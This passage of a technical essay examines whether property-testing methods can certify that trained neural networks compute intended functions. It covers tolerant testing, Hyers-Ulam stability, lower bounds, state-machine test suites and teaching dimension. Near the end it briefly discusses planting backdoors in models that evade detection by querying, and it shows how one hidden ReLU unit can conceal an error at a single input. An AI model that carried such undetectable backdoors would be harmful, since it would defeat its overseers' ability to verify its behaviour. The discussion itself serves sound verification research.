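The theorem for polynomials also requires f to be bounded in some ball around the origin. In 1905, Georg Hamel showed that some nonlinear functions satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all real x and y. These functions would pass every check, although they are unbounded on every interval. Requiring boundedness rules them out, and so does requiring continuity, which Fleming and Yoshida assume when they test for linearity. A ReLU network satisfies both conditions because it computes a continuous function, and continuous functions are bounded on a ball.

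### Photographs and text

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255. Such lists form a group under entry-by-entry addition modulo 256, so if r is uniform, x + r is uniform too, whatever photograph x is. Both queries in a vote would therefore look like television static. An image classifier isn't trained on static, and static has no correct label, so the classifier's outputs on these queries can't be combined to recover the label of x.

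The Gaussian version has the same fault. Fleming and Yoshida shrink the input to a length of at most 1/50, then combine it with Gaussian noise, which has a length of about 388 in 150,528 dimensions. The noise is therefore over 19,000 times as large as the shrunken photograph. An exactly linear function preserves the small difference the photograph makes, so the vote recovers it, but a classifier that outputs only a label would almost always give the same label with or without the photograph.

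Text is no easier. We could number the tokens in a vocabulary and add two prompts token by token, but the sum would be a random string of word fragments. We cannot infer anything useful about the answer to a prompt from the answers to two such strings.

Goldreich and Ron describe a compromise proposed by Balcan and colleagues, in which the tester receives a large pool of unlabelled inputs and may query f only on members of the pool. If the pool consists of real photographs, every query is a real photograph. Choosing from the pool helps when answers are hard to obtain, because the tester can pick the most informative inputs. But the pool doesn't supply a relation between photographs, and the tester can't use a relation that needs x + y unless the pool contains x + y.

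Mirroring a photograph produces another natural input, but far too many functions satisfy relations of that kind. The additive relations narrow the class to functions determined by a few coefficients, but only by using inputs from across the whole domain, and for photographs almost all of that domain looks like static.

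## Relations that a trained network satisfies only approximately

The linearity and low-degree tests reject a model at the first relation it violates. This suits a conventional program, because a programmer can fix each fault the test finds, but a trained network usually still has some error. A network that outputs whole numbers, like the modular-addition transformer, may be exactly right on most inputs and wrong on the rest, while one that outputs real numbers may be slightly wrong on every input, for example returning 12.003 for 5 + 7. A tester has to tolerate both kinds of error without accepting bad networks.

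### Wrong answers on some inputs

Suppose a network for addition modulo p is right on 99% of input pairs and its errors don't cancel within a check. Each linearity check uses three outputs, so the network passes about 97% of checks. It passes 300 in a row with probability 0.97³⁰⁰, or about one in 10,000. A tester with one-sided error will therefore almost certainly reject the network, even though self-correction could use its outputs to recover the right answer at every input.

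The tester can instead count the failures. Let q again be the failure rate and τ the distance to the nearest homomorphism. For q below 2/9, the theorem of Ben Or and colleagues and the fact that each check makes three uniform queries together give

q/3 ≤ τ ≤ (3 − √(9 − 24q))/12.

A failure rate q of 3% puts the distance between 1.00% and 1.02%, while a rate of 20% gives a wider range, from 6.7% to 7.9%. When q is small, nearly all the uncertainty comes from measuring it. If 30 of 1,000 random checks fail, the 95% exact binomial interval for q runs from 2.0% to 4.3%, which puts the distance between 0.7% and 1.5%. Those checks take 3,000 runs of the network. Finding 30 errors in 3,000 comparisons with a reference would give about the same interval for the distance.

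For functions from n bits to one bit, with addition modulo 2, the failure rate q of a random check and the distance τ from f to the nearest linear function satisfy a simpler bound at every distance, τ ≤ q ≤ 3τ. To prove the lower bound, let c(ℓ) be the share of inputs on which f agrees with a linear function ℓ minus the share on which it disagrees. This equals 1 − 2·dist(f, ℓ), so the largest c(ℓ) is 1 − 2τ. By Fourier analysis, the squares of all the c(ℓ) add up to 1, and a random check passes with probability ½ + ½ Σ c(ℓ)³. Replacing one factor in each cube with the largest c(ℓ) cannot lower the sum, so the pass rate is at most ½ + ½(1 − 2τ) = 1 − τ, and q is at least τ. When errors are rare, q is close to 3τ. For a random function, q and τ are both close to one half.

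### Tolerant testing

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004) formalized this idea in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*. A tolerant tester must accept any function within distance ε₁ of the property and reject any function farther than ε₂ from it. The paper also defines distance approximation, in which the algorithm estimates the function's distance from the property.

Suppose the owner of the 60-bit network wants to accept it if its distance is at most 0.5% and reject it if its distance is above 1%. A network in the first group fails at most 1.5% of linearity checks, and one in the second fails more than 2.94%. The tester can run 1,150 checks and accept the network if at most 24 fail, which is wrong at most 5% of the time for either group. This takes 3,450 runs, compared with 303 for the linearity test that stops at the first failure. Comparing outputs with a reference would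 take about 3,150 runs for the same limits, so the increase comes mostly from the tolerance rather than the lack of a reference.

Ron (2025) explains in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* that tolerant testing and distance approximation are nearly interchangeable. An estimate of the distance accurate to within (ε₂ − ε₁)/2 gives a tolerant tester, which distinguishes distances of at most ε₁ from those above ε₂. Conversely, running a tolerant tester with limits of 1/3 and 2/3 eliminates either the top third or the bottom third of the possible distances. Ten such steps, each applied to the remaining range and repeated enough to be reliable, locate the distance to within 1%.

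Ron also notes that any tester whose queries are each uniform already tolerates a small distance. A tester that makes m queries meets an error with probability at most mε₁, so a one-sided tester accepts with probability at least 2/3 when ε₁ is at most 1/(3m). For the 303-query linearity test, this guarantees tolerance up to a distance of 0.11%. The evenly spaced low-degree test for degree 20 needed 2,899 rounds of 22 queries each, so its guaranteed tolerance is only 0.0005%.

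Counting failures does not always reveal the distance. Take a list of n different numbers that should be in increasing order. A known tester picks a random position, reads the number there, and runs a binary search for it. If the list is sorted, every search ends where it started. Ron gives two lists for which half the searches fail:

- In 2, 1, 4, 3, …, n, n − 1, every neighbouring pair is swapped. Half of the entries have to change before the list is sorted, so the distance is 1/2.
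- In 1, 2, …, n/2 − 1, n, n/2, …, n − 1, only the entry n is out of place, and the distance is 1/n.

In the second list, n sits at the midpoint, where every binary search begins. A search for any number from the upper half compares it with n, moves to the left half and fails. One wrong entry can cause this many failures because the searches don't query positions uniformly. The linearity test does query inputs uniformly, so an error at one input affects only the few checks that use it.

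Parnas and her co-authors handled sorted lists differently, by estimating how many out-of-order pairs one can pick from the list without using an entry twice. If no further pair can be added, the number of entries that must change is between the number of pairs and twice that number. Their tester therefore requires ε₂ to be slightly more than 2ε₁, and its number of queries is polynomial in the logarithm of n. Ron reports that Saks and Seshadhri later removed the factor of 2.

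### Properties for which tolerance is expensive

Some properties are easy to test in the ordinary sense but hard to test tolerantly. Fischer and Fortnow (2006), in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, give an example. The input is a list that should contain n − 1 copies of a table for a function f from {1, …, n} to itself, followed by one table for its inverse g. An ordinary tester checks that the copies agree and that f(g(i)) = g(f(i)) = i for random i. A tolerant tester cannot rely on g, because the table for g takes up only 1/n of the list. A list with an invertible f and arbitrary values in place of g is therefore very close to the property, and the tester must accept it. The tester has to decide from f alone whether an inverse exists, which takes many more queries.

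In that example, each entry is a number that can take n values. Fischer and Fortnow proved that the same gap exists for strings of bits. Their first construction has many copies of a table for a linear function h, which adds up some subset of n input bits. The subset must satisfy a condition that is hard to test from h, such as containing exactly half the bits. Another table, L, lists the value of every possible yes/no function on this subset. One of those functions is "yes" only when the subset contains exactly half the bits, so an ordinary tester looks up its value in L, using self-correction, and checks that L and h describe the same subset. But L is a tiny part of the string, so a tolerant tester must accept an otherwise valid string in which L is all zeros. It then has to test the condition from h alone, which is hard.

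No fixed number of queries is enough for a tolerant tester of this property, however small the distance it must tolerate. A second construction raises the number of queries needed to a fixed power of the string's length n. Ron reports that Ben-Eliezer, Fischer, Levi and Rothblum later raised it to nearly n, for a property that an ordinary tester can still check with a number of queries that depends only on ε.

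Monotonicity, unlike these properties, is not artificial. For yes/no functions of d bits, Ron cites an ordinary tester whose number of queries grows roughly as √d. That tester fixes its queries in advance, and a tolerant tester that does the same needs a number of queries that grows exponentially in d^(1/4). It is therefore much harder for an owner to show that a loan model is almost monotone than to run a test that rejects models far from monotone but may also reject slightly imperfect ones.

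### Small errors at every input

A network that outputs real numbers will fail nearly every linearity check, if only by a small amount. For example, if it returns 12.003 for (5, 7), 7.001 for (3, 4) and 18.998 for the summed pair (8, 11), it fails by 0.006. The failure rate is therefore close to 100% for both good and useless networks. The modular-addition transformer avoids this problem because it returns the candidate with the highest score, and small errors in the scores rarely change which candidate that is.

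The obvious remedy is to accept a check when |f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ θ, for some tolerance θ. Passing such checks may not support a useful conclusion, since many small discrepancies might add up to a large one.

This was Ulam's question. Singleton (2006), in *The Life and Work of D.H. Hyers, 1913-1997*, recounts that Donald Hyers, then teaching at the University of Wisconsin, heard Ulam lecture on unsolved problems there in the autumn of 1940. Hyers published a partial answer the next year. For functions of real numbers, it says that if

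|f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ θ for every x and y,

then exactly one additive function a satisfies |f(x) − a(x)| ≤ θ for every x. The bound on the distance is the same θ as in the assumption.

The proof constructs a by repeated doubling. Setting y = x gives |f(2x) − 2f(x)| ≤ θ, and dividing by 2 gives

|f(2x)/2 − f(x)| ≤ θ/2.

The same inequality holds at 2ᵏx for every positive integer k. Dividing it by 2ᵏ shows that consecutive terms of the sequence f(x), f(2x)/2, f(4x)/4, … differ by at most θ/2, θ/4, θ/8 and so on. These bounds add up to θ, so the sequence converges to a limit a(x) that is within θ of f(x).

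The function a is additive. If we apply the original assumption to 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy and divide by 2ⁿ, the discrepancy is at most θ/2ⁿ. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so a(x + y) = a(x) + a(y) exactly.

Only one additive function, a, stays within θ of f. If another additive function b did too, a and b would differ by at most 2θ everywhere, including at nx for every positive integer n. Since both are additive, a(nx) − b(nx) = n(a(x) − b(x)), so a(x) and b(x) differ by at most 2θ/n for every n and must be equal.

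The constant is the best possible, because a function that always returns θ violates additivity by exactly θ, and the only additive function within a bounded distance of it is zero, which is θ away.

Coppersmith's function divides a whole number by 3 and rounds. On the ordinary integers, without the wrap-around modulo a power of 3, rounding breaks additivity by at most 1. Hyers's theorem therefore guarantees that some additive function is within 1 of it, and x/3 is within 1/3. A tester that requires exact equality counts each rounded answer as an error, even though the function is adequate for a user who wanted x/3 and can accept an error of 1/3.

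The argument needs very little from the inputs and outputs. Grabiec (1996), in *The generalized Hyers-Ulam stability of a class of functional equations*, states it for any inputs that have a commutative and associative addition, and for outputs that may be vectors. He also extends it to other relations, such as

f(√(x² + y²)) = f(x) + f(y),

which x² satisfies. The proof is the same except that it multiplies x by √2 at each step instead of 2. If a network trained to square numbers satisfies this relation to within θ for every pair, it is within θ of some fixed multiple of x², because a ReLU network is continuous.

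Relations that multiply outputs, such as f(x + y) = f(x)f(y) for the exponential function, behave differently. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry on stability, a real-valued function that satisfies this relation to within a constant ε for all inputs either satisfies it exactly or is bounded. If the function is bounded and M is the least upper bound on |f|, setting y = x gives M² ≤ M + ε, so with ε = 0.01 the function never exceeds 1.01. A ReLU network does not compute an exact exponential, so one that approximates eˣ well beyond x = 0 cannot satisfy the relation to within 0.01 everywhere. A fixed tolerance is therefore useful for this relation only over a limited range of inputs.

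### Errors that add up

Numerical errors can build up under the step relation f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1. If f(0) = 0 and each step is off by at most θ, the error after N steps can reach Nθ. For example, with θ = 0.001, the function f(x) = 1.001x passes every step check but is off by 1,000 at x = 1,000,000.

A function known to be correct at both ends can still be wrong in between. Suppose each step adds 1.001 up to the halfway point and 0.999 after it. The function is then correct at 0 and at 1,000,000, and every step is within the tolerance, but the value at 500,000 is off by 500. The addition relation reveals this error: with x = y = 500,000, the two outputs add up to 1,001,000, while f(1,000,000) is 1,000,000. If the tester draws x and y at random from the first half, the two sides differ by more than θ in about half of the checks.

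Checking the addition relation cannot detect the fault in f(x) = 1.001x, however, because that function is additive. As with modular addition, the tester has to identify which additive function the network is close to, but small numerical errors now affect the choice of input. Checking that f(1) is within 0.001 of 1 would pass 1.001x, while checking f(1,000,000) against 1,000,000 to the same tolerance would determine the slope to within about a billionth. A generator such as 1 is as good an input as any in exact arithmetic, but with numerical error the tester should use the largest inputs it can.

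### From every pair to a sample of pairs

Hyers's proof uses f at x, 2x, 4x and so on without end, but a network can't be run on inputs of unlimited size. Kiwi, Magniez and Santha, in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, proved a version for a finite range. Suppose f is defined on the integers from −2n to 2n, and f(x + y) differs from f(x) + f(y) by at most θ for all integers x and y from −n to n. Then f stays within 2θ of the straight line through the origin and (n, f(n)) on the range from −n to n.

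The proof extends f beyond the range by setting its value at x = kn + r to f(r) + k·f(n), where k is a whole number and r is the remainder. The extension satisfies the doubling relation to within 2θ, so Hyers's halving argument applies to it, and its limit is the line. The identification step also follows from the line. If f(n) is within θ of the intended value, f is within 3θ of the intended line across the whole range.

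That result still assumes that the relation holds for all pairs, but a tester checks only a sample. Kiwi and colleagues explain that Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld had already shown how to work from a sample when the tolerance is constant. Their argument has a robustness step, which goes from most pairs to all pairs, and a stability step, which is a theorem like Hyers's.

In the robustness step, Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld adapt self-correction by taking the median of the votes f(x + r) − f(r) instead of the most common value, because numerical error leaves hardly any two votes equal. If the votes are 5.01, 4.98, 5.00, 4.99 and 312, the median is 5.00, while the average is over 66. If more than half the votes lie within θ of some value, the median does too, however far off the others are. The corrected function then satisfies the addition relation approximately at every pair, and the stability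 step gives an exactly linear function near it.

Kiwi and colleagues prove a theorem with explicit constants for a constant tolerance θ, in which the tester draws x and y from −4n to 4n. If at most a share δ/384 of the checks miss by more than θ, some linear function is within 34θ of f on all but a share δ/6 of the inputs from −n to n. To limit the exceptions to 1% of those inputs, δ must be 6%, so at most one check in 6,400 can miss by more than θ. Establishing that at 95% confidence takes about 19,200 checks without a failure, or 57,500 runs, compared with 303 runs in the exact case.

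The theorem allows f to be badly wrong on a few inputs and slightly off on all the others, but its guarantee is much weaker than Hyers's. If f is within α of a linear function everywhere, the errors in three outputs can add up to 3α, so the tester has to set θ to at least 3α to be sure of accepting f. With θ at 3α, a pass guarantees accuracy only to within 102α.

The test is also harder to apply to trained networks because it queries x + y up to 8n but certifies only inputs up to n. A network trained on numbers up to 8,000 could be certified this way up to 1,000. For a network trained only up to 1,000, most of the queries needed to certify that same range would fall outside its training range.

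### Errors that grow with the input

A constant tolerance also doesn't suit the way computers store real numbers. Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the rounding error on a million is much larger than on ten. Kiwi and colleagues point out that a small constant tolerance rejects good programs on large inputs, while a large one allows serious errors on small inputs.

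The tolerance therefore grows with the inputs, as θ(|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ) for some power p below 1. If the relation holds within this tolerance for all pairs in the range, f(x) differs from a linear function by at most Kθ|x|ᵖ. The constant K is about 8 for p = 0.5 and 43 for p = 0.9, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

At p = 1, where the tolerance is a fixed percentage of the input, the theorem is false. A known counterexample is x·log₂(x + 1), extended symmetrically to negative numbers, which misses additivity by no more than |x| + |y|. Adding a thousandth of it to the identity gives

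f(x) = x + 0.001 · x · log₂(x + 1).

Every check on this function holds to within 0.1% of the size of the inputs. Yet f(x)/x rises from 1.001 at x = 1 to 1.02 at x = 1,000,000, so the function's error grows from 0.1% to 2%. Each doubling of the input adds about another 0.1%, and no individual check shows the drift. This is a problem because a fixed percentage is the natural tolerance for floating-point arithmetic. Kiwi and colleagues mention that Magniez later found a way to test functions that are linear in each variable, with error proportional to the function's value.

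### Many inputs and limited precision

Most networks take many numbers as input. Arora and colleagues extended approximate testing to polynomials of degree d in n real variables, with inputs drawn from an unknown distribution D. Their tester must accept a function f if some polynomial of degree at most d is within α of f at every input. It must reject f if every such polynomial differs from f by more than β on more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. Most of D must lie within a distance R of the origin. As in the exact version, the number of queries does not depend on n.

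The difficulty is the gap between α and β. The theorem requires

β ≥ 2^((2n)^O(d)) · Rᵈ · α,

where O(d) stands for some fixed multiple of d. Take a network with 1,000 inputs and d = 1, and suppose generously that the multiple is 1. The first factor is then 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰². To be sure of rejecting errors larger than 1, the tester may only promise to accept networks that are accurate to 600 decimal places. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. For d = 2, the number of decimal places rises to more than a million. The tester would need few runs of the network, but the theorem says nothing about any network that real hardware can run.

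A better analysis might reduce this large factor, so it does not prove that testing is impossible. Its size is consistent with the proof's heavy use of interpolation and extrapolation, which both magnify numerical error. Arora et al. show that the corrected function is a polynomial along each line in a small ball, combine these polynomials into one in all n variables by interpolating along one coordinate at a time, and extrapolate the result to the rest of the space.

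The possible error in each check also grows with the polynomial's degree d. The low-degree test multiplies outputs by binomial coefficients whose absolute values sum to 2^(d+1). If every output is off by up to α, a check can be off by up to 8α for d = 2 and about two million α for d = 20, compared with 3α for a linearity check.

Testing additivity alone requires much less precision. Arora and colleagues give a tester that needs bits of precision proportional only to the logarithm of n. The relation f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) applies to whole vectors, so the tester doesn't need to join coordinates together, and Hyers's constant is the same in every dimension. The largest loss of precision comes from Fleming and Yoshida's scaling. For a typical Gaussian input with 1,000 coordinates, multiplying the vote back up magnifies errors about 1,600 times. This loses 11 of the 24 significant bits in a 32-bit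 floating-point number, leaving 13.

The inputs must be precise too. Arora and colleagues also consider a tester that gets exact values of f but can query it only at points on a grid. For n = 1,000 and d = 1, their theorem requires a grid with at least 5 × 10¹⁴ steps per unit. That takes about 49 binary digits after the point, while a 32-bit floating-point number just above 1 has 23.

### Exact agreement in one region

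A network can also satisfy a relation perfectly in one region and fail it everywhere else. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

takes two ReLU units. It equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from there on. For x and y that are not negative and add up to at most 1, f(x) + f(y) equals f(x + y) exactly. For x and y above 1, the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is 1. On negative inputs f is 0, so the relation also fails for x = −0.5 and y = 0.5. A small change makes it exact on both sides of zero: ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 equals x from −1 to 1, and is constant beyond.

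This second function has slope 1 near the origin, so a tester who drew only small inputs would conclude that it is the identity. Over all real inputs, however, it misses additivity by at most 1, so by Hyers's theorem exactly one additive function stays within 1 of it. That function, which is the best additive fit overall, is zero.

The same thing happens in any ReLU network. Around almost every input there is a small neighbourhood in which each unit stays either on or off, and there the network computes a linear function plus a constant. For small enough shifts h and k, it therefore satisfies

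f(x + h + k) − f(x + h) − f(x + k) + f(x) = 0

exactly, apart from rounding. A network trained to recognise cats passes this check as easily as one trained to add, and so does a network with random weights. The result reflects the choice of ReLU units and carries no information about the intended function.

The testers for real-valued functions avoid this problem by comparing f with the extrapolated function on actual inputs. For example, ReLU(x + 10) − ReLU(x − 10) − 10 equals x from −10 to 10 and is constant on either side. The first stage draws its inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, which almost never produces a number outside that range, so the function passes and the votes recover the identity. If the actual inputs are spread evenly from −50 to 50, the function differs from the identity on 80% of them, and three comparisons would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. If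 the actual inputs all lie between −10 and 10, the tester correctly accepts, since the function equals the identity on all of them.

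## Why flexible networks cannot be certified exactly from few queries

The testers described so far can certify that a network is wrong on few inputs. None of them can certify that f equals the intended function g on every input. For functions as flexible as neural networks, no tester with a feasible number of queries can do so, and the argument is short:

1. A query reveals f at one input.
2. Any conclusion about another input has to come from prior knowledge that f belongs to some class of functions.
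3. Suppose the class contains g and also, for every input a, a function that differs from g only at a. Correct answers on all the other inputs fit both g and that function, so the tester has to try a too. Since a could be any input, the tester has to try them all.

Choosing inputs at random helps very little. Let N be the number of inputs, and suppose a tester makes at most m queries when run on g. Its probabilities of querying each input add up to at most m, so it queries some input a with probability at most m/N. If the tester is instead run on a function that differs from g only at a, it gets the same answers unless it queries a, so its chance of accepting changes by at most m/N. It should accept g with probability at least 2/3 and the altered function with probability at most 1/3, so m must be at least N/3. Arora and colleagues give a more general version, which they credit to Fischer,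 for functions that differ from g on a share ε of inputs. That version gives the 1/ε lower bound described earlier.

For addition modulo 113, the N/3 bound is 4,257 of the 12,769 pairs. It applies only if f could be any of the single-input deviations, so we next check whether networks can compute them.

### One unit is enough

Let the inputs be strings of n bits, and pick any string a. Give a ReLU unit the weight 1 for each position where a has a 1 and the weight −1 for each position where a has a 0. Then subtract one less than the number of 1s in a. For a = 1011, the unit computes

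ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2).

On 1011 the sum is 3 − 2 = 1. Each changed bit lowers the sum by 1, so on every other string the sum is zero or negative and the unit outputs 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 on exactly one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

For n = 60, there are 2^60 (about 1.15 × 10^18) such units, one for each input. Adding one to a network takes 60 input weights, a constant and an output weight. This changes the network's output only at input a, by the value of the output weight. In a deeper network, one more unit per layer can carry the signal forward, because ReLU leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

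A tester that must accept a correct network and reject all these deviations needs at least 3.8 × 10¹⁷ queries, which would take about 12,000 years at a million queries a second. Certifying a distance of at most 1% takes only 299 random comparisons. Knowing the network's size helps only if that size leaves no room for the extra unit, and trained networks usually have more units than their task requires.

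The problem remains with real-valued inputs. If each of the 60 coordinates can take any value from 0 to 1, the same unit is positive only near one corner of the cube, in about 10⁻⁸² (1/60!) of its volume.

These limits apply only to testers that rely on outputs alone. A tester that reads weights, like Czumaj and Sohler's, could find the extra unit directly.

### Classes in which a few queries settle equality

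Suppose instead that f and g are polynomials of degree at most d modulo a prime q. If they are different polynomials in one variable, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. It has at most d roots, so f and g agree on at most a fraction d/q of the inputs. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma gives the same bound for any number of variables.

With d = 10 and the 61-bit prime q = 2⁶¹ − 1, this fraction is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. One comparison at a random input is therefore enough to tell whether f equals g everywhere, with a smaller chance of error than most hardware has. If f and g have only one variable, comparing them at 11 different inputs settles it with certainty.

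This works because no two functions in the class differ at only one input. A function of one variable that is 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else is also a polynomial modulo q, but its degree is q − 1, which is too high for the class.

For a program that only adds and multiplies, anyone can work out the degree limit by reading the code. A trained network has no such code, and the low-degree test can't establish the limit because it only shows that f is close to a low-degree polynomial. A network that multiplies correctly modulo a 60-bit prime except at one pair of inputs would almost always pass that test.

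For polynomials whose variables and outputs are single bits, with addition modulo 2, raising the maximum degree d enlarges the class and increases the number of random checks needed. Two different polynomials of degree at most d differ on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the inputs. For d = 10, this is one input in 1,024, so 3,067 random comparisons are enough to test whether two polynomials are equal at 95% confidence. For d = 60 and 60-bit inputs, the class contains every possible function, and two functions may differ on only one of the 2⁶⁰ inputs.

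### State machines

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Each output depends only on the current state and the symbol just read. Even a small machine gives outputs for infinitely many strings. But if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, a finite set of test strings is enough to determine whether two machines give the same outputs on every string, as Chow (1978) proved in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*.

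His construction, now called the W-method, tests every input sequence formed by joining three strings. The first leads to a state of the intended machine. The second is any string of up to k + 1 symbols, where k is the number of extra states that the machine under test might have. The third comes from a set that contains, for every two states of the intended machine, a string that distinguishes them by their outputs.

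*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a four-state machine that accepts a string of a's and b's if its next-to-last letter is a. The strings that reach the four states are the empty string, a, aa and ab. The empty string and a are enough to distinguish the states. With k = 0, the construction gives 14 test strings, none longer than four letters. Any machine with at most four states that gives the right answer on those 14 strings is right on all strings.

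A machine that reads numbers and outputs their running total modulo 113 needs 113 states, one for each total. The W-method tests it with 12,769 strings of at most three numbers, as many strings as there are entries in the addition table. If the tested machine has no more than 113 states, passing certifies its totals for lists of any length. Allowing one extra state raises the number of strings to about 1.4 million, and allowing ten raises it to about 4 × 10²⁴. In general, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows at most as n²s^(k+1), where n is the number of states in the intended machine, s the number of symbols, and k the number of extra states allowed.

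Exponential growth in k is hard to avoid because some machines work like a combination lock, behaving correctly until they receive one particular string of symbols and then giving a wrong output. Recognising a string of k symbols takes only about k extra states, but there are sᵏ possible strings to check. In a ReLU network, one extra unit is enough to hide an error, because it can single out an input of any length.

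If the number of states is unlimited, no finite set of tests is enough. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain that a machine can match the intended one through the longest test and deviate afterward. They also argue that small values of k are unrealistic for software, because each added yes/no variable can double the number of states.

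They instead assume that a tester can reach every state of the machine by a string from a chosen set followed by at most k further symbols, and they prove that the W-method's tests remain complete under this assumption. For the running-total machine with k = 1, the same 1.4 million strings cover machines with more than 12,000 extra states instead of one. Long combination locks are still excluded by the assumption rather than by the tests.

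Chow set the limit by judgment. When he applied the method to three software designs, he assumed each time that the correct machine had as many states as the design. For a process-control module with five states and four input signals, 48 test strings revealed an error that simpler rules for choosing tests could miss.

Hardware guarantees a limit on the number of states in a neural network that reads one symbol at a time, but the limit is too large to be useful. A network that stores 100 numbers of 16 bits each between symbols has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹.

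### Teaching dimension

Learning theory has a general measure of how many queries certainty requires, called the teaching dimension. The teaching dimension of g is the size of its smallest teaching set, which is a set of inputs on which g's outputs distinguish it from every other function in the class. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), Goldman and Kearns (1995) used this measure to describe how few well-chosen examples could identify a function to a learner. A tester who knows g can use the same examples to check f, because if f belongs to the class and matches g on a teaching set, f equals g.

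The definition in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) takes the largest value over the whole class. A certificate concerns only one intended function, so the value for that function matters here. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) also focuses on the value for an individual function.

| What the tester knows about f | Intended function | Teaching dimension |
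|---|---|---|
| It has the form ua + vb modulo 113 | Addition | 2 |
| It is a polynomial in a and b of degree at most 2, modulo 113 | Multiplication | 6 |
| It is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most 10, modulo a 61-bit prime | Any in the class | 11 |
| It is symmetric in a and b, modulo 113 | Addition | 6,441 |
| It takes two numbers modulo 113 and returns one | Addition | 12,769 |
| It outputs 1 on at most one 60-bit input and 0 elsewhere | 1 on one given input | 1 |
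| It outputs 1 on at most one 60-bit input and 0 elsewhere | Always 0 | 2⁶⁰ |

*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) uses a small version of the class in the last two rows as an example. If f should output 1 on a given input, the tester can try that input. Showing that f never outputs 1 requires trying every input. Someone who wants to show that a model never produces a certain output faces the same problem.

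The table gives the number of queries needed for complete certainty. Accepting a small chance of error reduces the 11 queries for a polynomial to one random query. For the function that is always 0, allowing error saves at most two thirds of the queries at the usual success probability of 2/3.

A class can be easy to learn approximately and still have a huge teaching dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its functions produce every combination of yes/no answers. It is 1 for the class in the last two rows. When the VC dimension is low, a few random examples are enough to learn a good approximation. Yet *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes that an infinite class of VC dimension 1 can have no function with a finite teaching set.

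### Does training rule out these deviations?

The main reply is that training does not produce arbitrary networks. A network with the extra unit exists, but there is no obvious reason why gradient-based training on correct examples would produce it. Many researchers think training favours simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. If so, the class of functions that f might realistically compute is much smaller than the class the architecture can represent.

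Simplicity bias is a reasonable basis for expecting a network to be right, but it is harder to turn into a certificate, because querying adds almost nothing to it. Suppose 90 in 100 training runs produce a network that adds 60-bit numbers perfectly, and the other ten produce a network that is wrong on a single pair of numbers. Practically all 100 networks will pass any feasible test, so the probability that a passing network is perfect is still about 90%. That confidence comes entirely from knowing how often training produces a perfect network, which has to be estimated from evidence about simplicity bias.

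For small domains, one can measure how often training produces a network with errors, for example by training many networks for p = 113 with different random seeds and checking the full table of each. By the usual sample-size formula, if 59 networks in a row had no errors, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of networks from that training procedure have any. But this result would cover only networks for p = 113. Applying it to a 60-bit prime, with a different input format and a training set that covers almost none of the table, requires a theory of how errors change with size.

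A general preference for short descriptions would not be enough either. Suppose training produces each function with probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. For a yes/no function of 60 bits, describing "g, except at a" takes about 60 more bits than describing g, to specify a, plus a constant c bits for the rest. Each deviation is then 2^(60 + c) times less likely than g. But there are 2⁶⁰ of them, so together they are 2⁻ᶜ times as likely as g. This ratio is about 3% if c is 5 and 0.1% if c is 10. The evidence would have to determine c for real networks, and showing that training generally prefers simple functions does not determine it.

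A bias towards simple functions helps only where the intended function is the simplest one that fits the training data. For example, every year divisible by four between 1901 and 2099 is a leap year. A network trained on dates from that period would probably learn this rule, which is simpler than the full one and fits every example, but gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100.

The most useful result would be to show that a given training procedure almost always produces a network that is either exactly right or wrong on at least, say, 1% of inputs. With such a gap, 299 correct answers on random inputs would be strong evidence that the network is exactly right. Low-degree polynomials provably have such a gap, because any two different ones disagree on most inputs. For trained networks, the gap would be an empirical claim about one training procedure, and a single network wrong on only a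 handful of inputs would count against it.

A guarantee based on the training procedure would cover only networks that come straight from that procedure. Whoever supplies the network can edit the weights afterwards or train it differently from what they claim. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the supplier can deviate in ways that no efficient querying can detect.

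### When the model changes during the test

So far we have assumed that querying f does not change it. As noted earlier, the operator of a remote service can violate this assumption. Some systems also change in response to the queries themselves. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a navigation app that revises its congestion estimates when people ask about routes.

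*Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma, 2021) introduced the model mentioned earlier, in which an adversary can erase t values of f after each query. It proved that testing whether a function from n bits to one bit is linear takes more than log₂ t queries in this model. The tester learns about linearity only from an input that is a sum of earlier ones. After i queries there are at most 2ⁱ such sums, so an adversary with t ≥ 2ⁱ can erase them all. The remaining answers look the same for a random linear function as for a random function. If the adversary can erase a million values after each query, the tester needs at least 20 queries.

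Ben-Eliezer and colleagues achieved the best possible growth rate in the number of queries, 1/ε + log t, with a test whose last query is hard to guess. The tester queries an even number of random inputs, then queries the sum of a randomly chosen half of them. With 40 inputs there are about 138 billion possible sums, so an adversary who erases a million values per query can block only a tiny share of them.

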